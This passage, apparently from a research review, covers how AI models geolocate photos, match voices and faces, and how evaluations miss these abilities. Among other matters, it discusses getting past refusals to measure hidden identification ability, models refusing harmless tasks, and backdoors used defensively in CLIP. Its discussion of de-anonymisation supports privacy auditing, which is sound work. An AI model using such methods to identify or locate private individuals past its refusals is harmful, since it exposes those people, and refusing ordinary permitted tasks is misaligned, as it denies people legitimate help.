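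About 85% of the photos in the social-media set contain text, so GPT-4.1 may owe some of its 61% score to reading signs. The set has 1,000 photos, but all 25 scores on it are whole percentages, which suggests that Grainge and colleagues tested the models on about 100 of them. With that sample size, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way. GPT-4.1's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 60%, could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between social-media photos and street views is far too large to be.

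The street views in this test included rural areas, while all of GeoAgent's came from cities. This difference and GeoAgent's newer models probably explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, tested even newer models. They built PAVED, a set of 2,524 street views from places where people had checked in on the app Foursquare, and removed indoor scenes and famous landmarks. The table gives the share of guesses within 25 km.

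| Model | Im2GPS3k (Flickr) | PAVED (street views) | MAPBench-V2 (Chinese cities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5% | 39.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 51.2% | 54.7% | 45.1% |
| GeoCLIP | 32.2% | 24.5% | 6.0% |

The general-purpose models beat GeoCLIP, a specialist model trained to match photos with coordinates, on every image set. GPT-5.5 was ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash on Flickr photos but 15 points behind on PAVED, so a ranking on one image set may not hold on another. Finding the exact street is still much harder than finding the city. Gemini 3.0 Flash placed 14.9% of PAVED images within 500 m, and GPT-5.5 placed 5.3%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may well do better.

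Tools can also raise accuracy. Jiang and colleagues built a system around Gemini 3.0 Flash that proposes up to three locations and checks them with text recognition, web search and maps. The system raised the share of guesses within 25 km of the true location from 54.7% to 60.0% on PAVED, and from 45.1% to 63.2% in Chinese cities.

### Two scores for the same model

*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (Yang and Deng, April 2026) reports much lower scores for Gemini 3.0 Flash on Im2GPS3k than Jiang and colleagues reported in August.

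| Guesses within | Yang and Deng | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 20.7% | 51.2% |
| 200 km | 23.6% | 64.2% |
| 750 km | 26.8% | 80.1% |
| 2,000 km | 29.2% | not reported |

Any guess within 750 km is also within 2,000 km, so the two papers differ by at least 51 points at the largest distance.

Different images are an unlikely explanation, because GeoCLIP and another model, GeoVista, have almost the same scores in both papers. However, the papers share a co-author and the later one may have reused earlier results, which weakens this evidence. The problem may also extend beyond Gemini, since GLOBE, a model trained for geolocation, scored 19.4% within 25 km in April and 35.1% in August.

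In the April scores, Gemini placed 18.5% of the photos within 10 km of their true locations, but only another 10.7% between 10 and 2,000 km away. This is odd because models that miss the city usually still get the right part of the world. In the same paper, GPT-5.2 placed 32.6% within 10 km and another 44.1% between 10 and 2,000 km away.

Missing answers would produce this pattern. Yang and Deng's scores would be about what they reported if Gemini was as accurate as in the August test, but their software received a usable answer for only 33% to 40% of the photos and counted the rest as wrong. The missing answers could be refusals, replies in the wrong format or place names that the mapping software failed to find. The example prompt in Yang and Deng's appendix asks for a country, city and address but no coordinates, so the software may have had to convert place names to coordinates. Jiang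 and colleagues looked for coordinates in the final answer, and also counted missing or unreadable ones as wrong. Neither paper reports how many answers were missing, so the cause remains unknown.

Missing answers can matter a lot in Grainge and colleagues' results. The last column of their main table has no heading but appears to give the share of failed responses. For Idefics-80B that share is 75.5%, yet its country score is 70.1% of images correct. Both can be true only if the country score leaves out the failures. OpenAI's o3 had the best city and country scores of the 25 models but apparently failed to answer 33.1% of the time, which may be why it placed only 37% of the social-media photos within 1 km.

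A score of zero can also result from the test rather than the model's ability. In the same study, two sizes of Gemma 3 scored identically in every column, including 0% within 1 km on social-media photos and 2.3% for naming the city. Grainge and colleagues note that Gemma consistently failed to make direct predictions. Yet in GeoAgent, Gemma 3 27B named the right city in 19.3% of rounds. In Locatelli and colleagues' probing test, a version of Gemma 3 had the lowest median error of the five caption-trained models.

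Evaluators should report how many photos the model did not answer for, and give accuracy both for all photos and for the answered ones. They should also count refusals separately from technical failures, because a model may refuse to disclose a location that it can identify.

### Photos and places from the training data

A model may locate a test photo because it was trained on that same photo and its caption. This would inflate the score, since memorizing one photo would not help the model locate a new one. But a model that has learned a street from other published photos can also locate a picture someone took there yesterday, so it poses a real risk to that person.

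Im2GPS3k is especially prone to the first problem because its photos come from Flickr and researchers have used it since 2017. Landmark photos may have the same problem, since Google Landmarks draws mostly on Wikimedia Commons, where titles and descriptions often name the place. Locatelli and colleagues checked for memorisation in another set of Flickr photos by removing images whose captions mentioned coordinates or countries, and their results hardly changed. But captions that named only a city or a monument could have passed this filter.

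Mukherjee and colleagues chose random points within each city, which made it less likely that a model had learned from a well-known photo of the spot. The Street View images could still have been in the models' training data, since they were typically two and a half to three years old.

Gemini may lead on PAVED, whose images come from Google Maps, because it was trained on Street View, which Google also owns. The papers cannot rule this out, but Gemini 3.0 Flash also beat GPT-5.5 by about 10 points in Chinese cities, where Google has published little street imagery, so special access to Street View isn't needed to explain its lead.

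In *Mission*, Liu and colleagues collected their own images partly to reduce leakage from existing collections. A more direct test would compare a model's accuracy on published street views with its accuracy on new, unpublished photos of the same spots. If the model did equally well on both, memory of particular images could not explain its accuracy. Photos of streets with no published imagery would show how far the ability extends to places the model has probably never seen.

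### Recognising landmarks and reasoning from small cues

A model can locate a photo of the Eiffel Tower just by recognising the tower and recalling where it is. Locating an ordinary street requires combining weaker clues, such as the language on a sign, the side of the road people drive on and the local plants. The ability to locate ordinary streets matters more for privacy because most people don't live near a famous monument.

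Liu and colleagues found that the earlier models they tested relied on knowledge of landmarks, while expert human players also used terrain, weather, buildings and vegetation. Newer models seem able to do more than recognise landmarks. Gemini 3.0 Flash placed over half of PAVED's images within 25 km of the correct location, even though Jiang and colleagues had removed the famous sights. But many of those images still contain shop names and road signs, so the model may have succeeded by reading them.

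Models still have more trouble locating less familiar places. In GeoAgent, accuracy in naming the city fell below 26% for the least-visited group of cities, such as Inuvik in Canada and Siem Reap in Cambodia. The models also had larger mean errors in developing countries than in developed ones, but the country's level of development made no significant difference once Mukherjee and colleagues accounted for how well known each city was.

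Misreading one small cue can lead a model to the wrong continent. Jiang and colleagues' system placed a Melbourne street in Munich, 16,120 km away, because it treated the name "KICKZ" on a sign as proof of a particular shop. GPT-5.5 placed a South African suburb in Luxembourg after misjudging which side of the road people drove on.

The cues a model lists are weak evidence of how it identified a location, just as its explanations are weak evidence of how it identified an author. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models often described Southeast Asian scenes correctly but named the wrong country, and mistook Thailand for Vietnam 23% of the time. When Llama 4 Scout explained its guesses for China, its most characteristic terms included the Google logo, which a private photo would not contain.

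An evaluator could separate these abilities by sorting test photos into those with a known landmark, those with readable text and those with neither, then reporting accuracy for each group. Blurring the text in the second group would show how much the model depended on reading it. High accuracy on the third group would be the strongest evidence that a model can tell where an ordinary picture of someone's street was taken.

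## Why standard evaluations miss these abilities

Often nobody tests a model for identification abilities. When someone does, the model can fail because it refuses to answer, because the test used the wrong people, or because the evaluator examined the wrong layer.

### Nobody looks for the ability

People usually choose a model by how well it does its intended job. A company that wants to detect breaking glass, for example, compares audio encoders on sound detection. It has little reason to check whether their embeddings also distinguish speakers, though Chhaglani found that some do.

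Privacy tests can have the same gap. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier privacy benchmarks for vision-language models mostly tested whether a model could spot private details such as phone numbers, or whether it refused sensitive requests. The images in those benchmarks were unrelated, so the benchmarks couldn't test whether a model links two images to one person. MultiPriv includes 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written profile, and asks models to connect faces, documents and other clues that belong to the same person.

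Relevant results sometimes exist under another name. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants can recognise a user's friends, pets and belongings, because this would make them more helpful. For people, the task is close to face verification. *SEA-SpeechBench* is a general test of speech understanding in 11 Southeast Asian languages, and one of its nine tasks is to tell whether two clips have the same speaker. An auditor can save work by looking for such results first.

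Testing an encoder for these abilities takes little effort. The evaluator lists the kinds of personal data its inputs will contain, such as voices, faces or home surroundings, and runs a nearest-neighbour test for each.

### Refusals scored as errors

The speaker task of *SEA-SpeechBench* tests whether a model can tell if two clips, separated by a beep, have the same speaker. About half the pairs match, so guessing would score about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 14.49%, the lowest of 15 models. However, it refused 89.5% of the questions, and every answer it gave was correct.

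These figures look impossible, since a model that answers 10.5% of the questions can't get 14.49% of them right. The explanation is that 14.49% is not an accuracy, although the paper's text calls it one. The tables give it as a macro-F1 score, averaged over eight datasets. For the answer "same", F1 is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's "same" answers that are right, and R is the share of all same-speaker pairs that it labels "same". Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "different".

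If every answer is right, precision is 1 and F1 is 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. This is larger than R unless R is 0 or 1. With R = 0.105 for both answers, F1 is 0.19. A model that answers 10.5% of the questions, all correctly, can have a macro-F1 between 10.5% and 19.0%, depending on how those questions are spread over the datasets, so 14.49% is possible.

If all of GPT-4o's answers were right, its scores on the individual datasets mean that it answered 8% to 9% of the questions when the instructions were in English and 11% to 12% when they were in the local languages. The reported 10.5% may combine the two.

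Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions, with accuracy c on those. If it had answered everything, its accuracy would have been between

ac and ac + (1 − a).

The lower bound assumes the model would have got every refused question wrong, and the upper bound assumes it would have got every one right. For GPT-4o, a = 0.105 and c = 1, so the range runs from 10.5% to 100%. The test is therefore almost no guide to how well GPT-4o can compare voices. Blind guessing on the refused questions would have raised its score to about 55%, close to the 58% of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

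Another model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored 15.55% and also refused often, but it made mistakes when it answered. Judged by scores alone, the two models would seem equally bad.

### Why the answered questions may not be typical

There are reasons to think the questions GPT-4o refused were harder than the ones it answered, so its 100% accuracy on the answered questions may overstate its real accuracy.

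GPT-4o's macro-F1 was 2% on the Burmese recordings and 28% on a Thai set of emotional speech, so some datasets supplied far more of the answered questions than others. GPT-4o may also refuse more often when a task is difficult. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* that it also refused harmless tasks, such as marking the beats in music. They suspect that its training discourages answers it is likely to get wrong. If GPT-4o refuses the harder pairs of voices for the same reason, its accuracy on the remaining pairs overstates its ability. Its audio version was barely better than chance at noticing inconsistent voices in *SpeakerSleuth*, which is another reason to treat that accuracy with caution.

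Some refusals have little to do with a task's difficulty. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o two tasks that both asked whether two clips had the same speaker. The model tended to refuse one and answer the other, probably because the instructions differed.

### The same problem with photos

In *FaceXBench*, Narayan, VS and Patel (2025) gave 28 models multiple-choice questions about faces and marked a reply wrong if their software could not find a chosen option in it. GPT-4o picked the right celebrity name for 28% of the questions, about what guessing would give, but it scored 78% on a separate task, recognising faces in high-resolution photos. Webster and Furon also got many correct names from it after bypassing its refusals.

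GPT-4o could score 28% by guessing every time, or by answering only 28% of the questions and getting them all right. Narayan and colleagues attribute its weak results on age, sex and race to refusals, which are a plausible cause of the celebrity score too.

In MMPB, Kim and colleagues introduced each person under a made-up label, using reference photos or a description, and then asked about new pictures. Individual models gave evasive answers, such as GPT-4o's "Unknown", to as many as 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often described the picture without answering the question. Kim and colleagues didn't count these descriptions as evasive because the descriptions lacked the usual wording of a refusal, so the count understates how often Claude failed to answer.

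Kim and colleagues also include explanations of the refusals, which the models apparently wrote. The one for GPT-4o attributes its behaviour to safety training and filters, and mentions the EU's AI Act. This may be correct, but a model can write a plausible account of its training without having any record of it. The explanation also lists Gemini among the models trained to avoid recognising people, but the Gemini models were the only commercial ones tested that did not give evasive answers.

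Sun and colleagues handle refusals better. They count refusals as failures, because a refusal protects the person, but they also report how accurate each model was when it answered. The last column below adds the share of refusals to the share of correct answers, which gives a rough upper bound on how often the model could have answered correctly.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Refused | Right, when it answered | Upper bound |
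|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 1% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 4% | 87% | 87% |
| QvQ-72B | 63% | 9% | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 39% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 45% | 91% | 91% |

(Another table in the paper puts GPT-5's refusal rate at about 50%, which would raise its upper bound to 96%.)

GPT-5 looks the safest of the five models if refusals count as failures, and among the most capable if refusals are excluded. The first column shows the risk in ordinary use of the product, and the last two show the risk from someone who gets around the refusals. The results come from invented people and tidy records, so accuracy on real, messier data could be lower.

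A score far below chance can be a sign that a model left questions unanswered. When shown reference photos, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 15.8% on MMPB, where every question had two or four options. Random guessing would have averaged at least 25%. Scores near or above chance can also hide missing answers, and these aren't necessarily refusals, as the conflicting location results for Gemini 3.0 Flash suggest.

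### Measuring the ability behind a refusal

The simplest improvement is to report the answer rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately, along with the bounds. This requires a reliable count of refusals, which is hard to get. Lin and colleagues counted them by searching for words such as "sorry" and by having a second language model judge each reply. The second model wrongly flagged ordinary replies as refusals in speech-recognition tasks. The word search missed cases in which GPT-4o transcribed a song's lyrics instead of rating the singing. Checking a sample by hand would show which count to trust for each task.

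Evaluators can then try to narrow the bounds. Each of the following methods has its own blind spot.

Forced-choice questions give the model a fixed set of options, which leaves less room for vague replies. They do not prevent refusals, as the FaceXBench results show.

With some models, an evaluator can read the probability of each possible answer even when the written reply is a refusal. Li and colleagues used such probabilities to find some voice-matching ability in Qwen2-Audio that its answers did not show. Safety training may also change these probabilities, so a result at chance does not prove that the ability is absent.

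The base model is the model before its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. It should refuse less often, but it may also misunderstand the question. Evaluators can check whether it understands by giving it a harmless task of the same form, such as asking whether two clips contain the same musical instrument. For most commercial models, only the developer can run this test.

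A probe on the model's internal embeddings can find identity information regardless of what the model writes. It can't show that the model would use that information in an answer, so it works best alongside one of the other methods.

In a fine-tuning test, the evaluator trains the model briefly on data from people who have consented, then tests it on other consenting people. It is hard to tell whether the training brought out an existing ability or created a new one. Shahgir and colleagues' squiggle-matching exercise is convincing evidence of an existing ability because it improved face matching without using any faces. Li and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 labelled pairs of voices, so it is much less clear how much that model could do before. Evaluators can measure accuracy after different amounts of training. If a few dozen examples produce most of the gain, the model probably had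 most of the ability already.

### Only famous people, or only a few candidates

Testing only celebrities can hide a model's ability to match strangers' faces. An evaluator who gave GPT-4o only the celebrity questions in FaceXBench would have concluded that it was bad with faces. Testing only unpublished writers can also mislead. A language model that names none of a dozen volunteers may still name a columnist from one paragraph, because naming depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has learned from.

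The tools that evaluators use can have the same blind spot. *Contrastive Privacy* (Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine, 2026) describes a test of whether an edited image still hints at what the editor removed. The test uses models such as CLIP to compare the edited image with a reference picture of the person and with an edited version of that reference. If the edited image is more similar to the unedited reference, some trace of the person may remain.

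For an invented person, the test found no such trace with the original measuring model. After Bissias and colleagues fine-tuned the model on that person, the same images failed the test. They passed again once the person's clothing was also edited out. An audit of photos of private individuals could therefore look reassuring only because the measuring model had never learned to recognise those people. The choice of measuring model also mattered for a famous person, Leonardo DiCaprio. Across 94 sets of images edited to hide his identity, three measuring models broadly agreed but sometimes differed on which edits hid him best.

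The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can greatly affect its difficulty. When Narayan and colleagues tested one model on guessing ages, it was right 88% of the time with randomly chosen wrong options, but only 53% of the time when the wrong options were close to the true age. Similarly, choosing from four names is much easier if only one fits the person's apparent sex and origin. If every model does well on such a list, we can't tell from the results which of them could find someone among thousands.

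A better test includes people with different amounts of public material, strangers in the matching tasks, wrong options that resemble the right one, and galleries of several sizes.

### One layer, one prompt, one language

The usual shortcut for evaluating encoders is to test only the last layer. In Gemma-4-12B, this would have missed nearly all the information about who is speaking. Testing every layer takes more computing time but no new data.

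For models that answer in words, the equivalent shortcut is to use a single prompt. Sun and colleagues found that asking for explicit reasoning steps raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy at linking personal information from 86% to as much as 93%, and Llama 4's from 85% to 91%. Narayan and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered three older models' face recognition scores by between 4 and 20 percentage points. The two studies' models and tasks differ too much to tell what caused the contrast, but it shows that no single style of prompt reliably brings out a model's best performance.

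The language of the test also affects scores. In *SEA-SpeechBench*, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-Omni scored 56% on comparing speakers when the instructions were in English and 44% when they were in the local languages. Refusal rates can change too. GPT-5 refused 56% of the questions in MultiPriv's Chinese reasoning tasks and 43% in the English ones, while Phi-3.5-Vision refused 28% in Chinese and 8% in English.

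Raising a model's reasoning effort can lower its score, even though it should make the model more capable. GPT-5 refused about 30% of MultiPriv's reasoning questions at low effort and 68% at high effort, and its overall score fell from 50% to 10%. Refusals do not seem to explain the whole drop. If the averages are comparable, roughly a fifth of the questions at high effort got wrong or unusable answers.

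Evaluators should therefore try several prompts, languages and effort settings. As with layers, they should choose the best combination using one group of people and report its accuracy on a different group.

### Old results for new models

A test result applies only to the model version tested, because a later version may be better or worse at identification. Claude Opus 4.7 named authors much more often than Opus 4.6 in Järviniemi's tests, so an audit of the older model would have given false reassurance about its successor.

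A new version can also appear less capable because it refuses more often. In MMPB, Kim and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.4% with reference photos, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 15.8%. The newer model often described the pictures without answering, so its vision probably had not become that much worse. Likewise, GPT-5 scored ten points below GPT-4o on MultiPriv, but the two were almost equally accurate when they answered.

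Models in the same family can differ too. InternVL2.5-78B, the largest of its family in MMPB, scored 60.0% when Kim and colleagues described each person or object in words, while the 38-billion-parameter version scored 72.2%. The larger model often replied that it could not recognise people. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may have extra safety measures because it was the only one in the family available through a public chat website.

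Published tests also tend to lag behind the models in use. *SEA-SpeechBench* appeared in September 2026, but the commercial models it tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers and auditors can keep a fixed set of private test samples and run it on every release, recording the exact model version, the settings and the answer rate. If the samples were published, later models may have learned from them.

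### What a system card can settle

According to Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which describes the model's risks and the measures taken against them, lists speaker identification among eight kinds of restricted output. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify speakers or infer their race, occupation, personality or gender. The model was supposed to answer cautiously about traits that a voice can plausibly reveal, such as accent. In the finished product, separate classifiers could also block or rephrase some outputs.

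These rules describe what GPT-4o should do when someone asks. Neither the rules nor a high refusal rate would show how often it would be right if it complied. Because the product also uses separate classifiers, a test of it may measure them as well as the model.

The rules also do not reliably predict a model's behaviour. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused nearly every request to classify a speaker's gender, as the rules require. In *SEA-SpeechBench*, however, it achieved a macro-F1 of 85% for gender on one set of English recordings, which required answering at least about 70% of the questions. The difference may come from the wording of the requests or a change in the model.

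Lin and colleagues' list covers audio, so a reader interested in faces, authors or photo locations needs separate evidence for each. For any of these abilities, the most useful system card entry would give details of who the test subjects were, how many candidates the model had to choose from, how often it answered and how often those answers were right. It would also include whether the developer repeated the test on the version of the model from before safety training.

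## Removing identity information from a representation

When an audit finds identity information in embeddings, the developer may try to remove it by changing the encoder, its inputs or its outputs so that someone who obtains the embeddings can no longer use them to recognise people. Teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about identity leaves the information in the model. Of the common removal methods, only linear erasure has a mathematical guarantee, and that guarantee covers only linear classifiers.

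### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict the unwanted trait from the embedding while the encoder learns its normal task. Write h for the encoder, c for the classifier that does the normal task, y for the right answer to that task and z for the unwanted trait. Training minimises

L(c(h(x)), y) + L(adv(g(h(x))), z),

where L is the prediction loss and g is a gradient reversal layer. On the way forward, g passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged. On the way back, when training sends corrections through the network, g multiplies them by −λ. The adversary therefore gets better at predicting z, while the encoder changes in whatever direction makes the adversary worse. A larger λ puts more pressure on the encoder.

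A representation can still contain information about a trait even when the adversary does no better than guessing, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets and used an adversary to remove the writer's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location and wording. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

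Without an adversary, the new classifier's accuracy was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed some of the identity information. The training also lowered accuracy on sentiment from 67.4% to 64.7%. Larger adversaries did not help on this task. Using five adversaries at once cut the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task.

New classifiers also recovered the traits from the tweets used in training, so overfitting does not explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that the encoder only has to defeat the current version of the adversary, which it can do by changing the form of the information without removing it. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee that a classifier trained later will fail to recover the traits.

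### Erasing what a linear classifier can use

In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the developer trains a linear classifier to predict the trait, deletes the directions in the embedding that the classifier uses, and repeats these steps until a new classifier can do no better than guessing. Each round may also delete useful information. In a comparison in *LEACE* (2023), 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from the embeddings of the language model BERT, and a classifier could still partly predict each word's part of speech. LEACE, the method the paper introduces, removed only 17 dimensions.

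LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It needs a sample of embeddings with labels for the trait, and has three steps:

1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. Find the directions in which the groups' average embeddings differ, and remove each embedding's component along them.
3. Undo the rescaling.

As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average embedding, W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, and P picks out the directions in which the averages differ. Afterwards every group has the same average embedding. No other edit of this linear kind achieves that with a smaller average squared change.

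If every group has the same average representation, a linear classifier trained with one of the usual convex loss functions can't get a lower loss than it could by giving every sample the same prediction. This is because, with a convex loss, the classifier's loss can't be lower than it would be if each sample were replaced by the average of its group. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can get a lower loss.

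A small example shows what this leaves out. Suppose that a feature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 for two speakers, but that its standard deviation is 1 for speaker A and 3 for speaker B. The averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression learns nothing. Yet values far from zero probably come from B. The two speakers are equally likely to produce a value t when

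exp(−t²/2) = ⅓ exp(−t²/18),

which gives t² = (9/4) ln 3, or t ≈ 1.57. A rule that assigns a sample to B when its absolute value exceeds 1.57 is right for 88% of A's samples and 60% of B's, or 74% on average.

Even a single cut-off beats guessing here. Assigning values above +1.57 to B and the rest to A correctly classifies 94% of A's samples and 30% of B's, or 62% on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of errors is not a convex loss, but "no linear classifier" is a slight overstatement.

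The gap is large in real encoders. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes of celebrity photos, such as smiling, from the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder. It then measured how well probes could still detect those attributes, using AUROC, the chance that a random photo with the attribute scores higher than a random photo without it, so 0.5 means guessing. A linear probe tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires, so an audit that ran only this test would have found the erasure perfect. On new people, linear probes scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

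Erasing identity is harder than erasing these two-valued attributes. With k groups, LEACE removes up to k − 1 directions, so it removes one for sex and 17 for 18 parts of speech. Erasing the identities of the 1,251 speakers in VoxCeleb1 could require removing 1,250 directions, which is more than the 768 numbers in many embeddings. If the speakers' average embeddings differ in every direction, LEACE turns all the embeddings into the same list of numbers, which makes them useless.

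A developer could instead erase only the main directions that separate speakers. Liu, Tang and Goldwater found that in CPC-big these were almost perpendicular to the directions that separate phones, so erasing them might do little harm to speech recognition, but the developer would lose the guarantee. The theorem also covers only the people in the labelled sample, and an attacker may want to identify someone else.

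### Training on altered voices

If the same words in two different voices produce the same embedding, the embedding can't reveal the voice. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ContentVec*, tried to train a version of HuBERT with this property. They made three changes:

1. They used voice-conversion software to turn every training recording into the voice of one speaker, and computed the targets for masked prediction from the converted recordings. The targets then contain little information about the original voice.
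2. They altered each recording twice, scaling its pitch and resonances by random factors of up to 1.4 in either direction. Training rewards the encoder for giving the same moment similar embeddings in both versions. The negatives come from the same recording, so the voice is no help.
3. They gave the part of the network that predicts the targets a separate embedding of the speaker's voice. If prediction still requires some information about the voice, the encoder does not have to supply it.

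Qian and colleagues report that these changes lowered speaker identification accuracy by up to 36% compared with a HuBERT retrained the same way without them. They do not specify whether this means percentage points. If the retrained model was close to HuBERT's usual 81.4% on SUPERB's 1,251 speakers, accuracy would have fallen to about 45% if the figure is in percentage points, or about 52% if it is relative. Either would be a large reduction, but the speakers would still be far from anonymous.

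Removing some of the speaker information helped with several speech tasks. The word error rate fell from 6.5% to 5.7%, and the phone error rate from 5.2% to 4.9%. But the model did worse at finding a spoken phrase in a collection of recordings, and Qian and colleagues list a slight loss of content as a limitation. The training also made regional accents harder to recognise, which might help privacy but would be a drawback in an app that teaches pronunciation.

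In ContentVec, speaker identification accuracy fell until the ninth layer, most sharply before the seventh, and then rose slightly. Sharing representations from the early layers therefore protects a speaker's identity much less than sharing those from the last layer.

### Anonymising speech for dialogue models

Another option is to disguise the voice before the model processes it, leaving the model itself unchanged. This has become more relevant with full-duplex dialogue models, which listen and speak at the same time and so compute embeddings of the user's voice throughout a conversation. Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (March 2026) tested two of these models, Moshi and SALM-Duplex, in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*. They trained a speaker-verification network on the models' internal embeddings, with and without anonymisation software.

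In the "sound" condition, the software changes the recording and passes it to the ordinary encoder. In the "features" condition, a new encoder anonymises the speech as it encodes it, which requires retraining the dialogue model. Answer quality is the similarity in meaning between the model's answers and reference answers.

| Model (encoder) | Anonymised | EER | Linkability | Quality, written answers | Quality, spoken answers |
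|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | No | 6.4% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Moshi | Sound | 36.9% | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SALM-Duplex (new) | No | 11.2% | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| SALM-Duplex (new) | Features | 41.0% | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| SALM-Duplex (original) | No | 28.5% | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| SALM-Duplex (original) | Sound | 34.6% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

(Linkability here comes from a framework designed around EU data-protection law, and may not be the measure D defined earlier. Lower is more private.)

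The 41.0% EER is the best, but achieving it lowers answer quality more than the two rows for the new encoder show. A developer starting with the original SALM-Duplex would first have to replace its encoder, so quality would fall from 0.59 to 0.39 for written answers and from 0.50 to 0.20 for spoken ones. Anonymising the audio for the original model achieves almost the same linkability, 0.24, with much better answers.

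Before anonymisation, the original encoder already revealed fairly little about who was speaking, probably because it came from a speech recogniser, which needs little information about the speaker's voice. Moshi's encoder and the new one learned to reproduce speech in detail, which requires that information. Choosing a suitable encoder may therefore protect users as much as adding anonymisation later.

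Anonymised speech still revealed more about the speaker's identity as conversations went on. Over ten turns, privacy (1 minus linkability) fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for the anonymised SALM-Duplex and from 0.83 to 0.67 for Moshi. Kuzmin and colleagues regard all their leakage figures as lower bounds. They call their attacker "lazy-informed", which in this field usually means one who anonymises the reference recordings but has not trained on anonymised speech. An attacker with that training might well succeed more often. The privacy tests also used audiobook recordings, not real conversations.

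### Redirecting names and faces in CLIP

Removing one person from a model requires a more specific method than erasing identity in general. *Defending Our Privacy with Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP using backdoors, a technique borrowed from attackers. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case the person's name or face.

One method removes a person's name from CLIP's text encoder by fine-tuning a copy of the encoder for a few minutes. Training keeps the copy's embeddings of ordinary captions close to the original encoder's, but moves the embedding of any caption containing the name to where the original puts the same caption with "human" in place of the name. Another loss term keeps the copy's weights close to the original weights. For faces, the method fine-tunes a copy of the image encoder in the same way, using about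 30 photos of the person and moving their embeddings to the average embedding of many people's faces.

Hintersdorf and colleagues started with celebrities whom the identity inference attack had detected, so the attack's success rate before the defence was 100%. Redirecting the names reduced it to zero, even with 64 names at once, and lowered CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects by less than a percentage point. Redirecting faces worked less well, perhaps because a face varies from photo to photo while a name does not. The attack never succeeded when they had redirected one or two faces, but it succeeded increasingly often as they added more. With 64 faces, accuracy at recognising objects fell by 4.7 percentage points. Redirecting both names and faces reduced the attack's success rate to zero for every number of people tested.

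The method has no formal guarantee. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect that a nickname, such as "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger, could get around the defence if only the text encoder has changed. They measured success only by whether CLIP could still name the person. If all photos of one person end up with nearly the same representation, they may be easier to link to each other than before, even though CLIP can no longer name the person.

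The edit may also reveal who asked for it. Hintersdorf and colleagues reject a simple filter for names because its list would disclose private information. But someone who suspects that a name was removed could check whether the edited encoder treats it like the word "human".

### Releasing a coarser output

Sometimes the recipient needs only an answer computed from an embedding. Vimalkanth and Mitra examined this option for eye tracking in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (September 2026). They simulated a lensless camera, whose raw images people can't interpret, and trained small neural networks to recognise 36 people from its output. The networks identified the right person from 96.7% of the raw images, compared with 97.7% of ordinary eye photos, and from 94.3% of the gaze model's embeddings. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

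Three further outputs of the same model revealed less:

| Released output | Identity recovered | Average gaze error |
|---|---|---|
| One of 128 zones that the person may be looking at | 38.1% | 7.43° |
| The difference between the exact gaze and the centre of the zone | 62.1% | not applicable |
| The exact gaze direction | 72.6% | 7.14° |

Releasing only the zone cut recovery almost in half and added 0.29 degrees of error. The middle row matters if a device releases the zone but logs the difference, since anyone who obtains the log can often identify the user.

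Replacing a gaze with the centre of its zone adds little error only because the tracker is already imprecise. The zones measure 7.5 by about 5.6 degrees, so the replacement shifts a gaze by about 2.5 degrees on average if gazes are spread evenly. This shift hardly matters when the tracker's error is 7 degrees, but it would be the main source of error for a calibrated tracker like the one in a separate experiment by Vimalkanth and Mitra, which was off by only 1.42 degrees.

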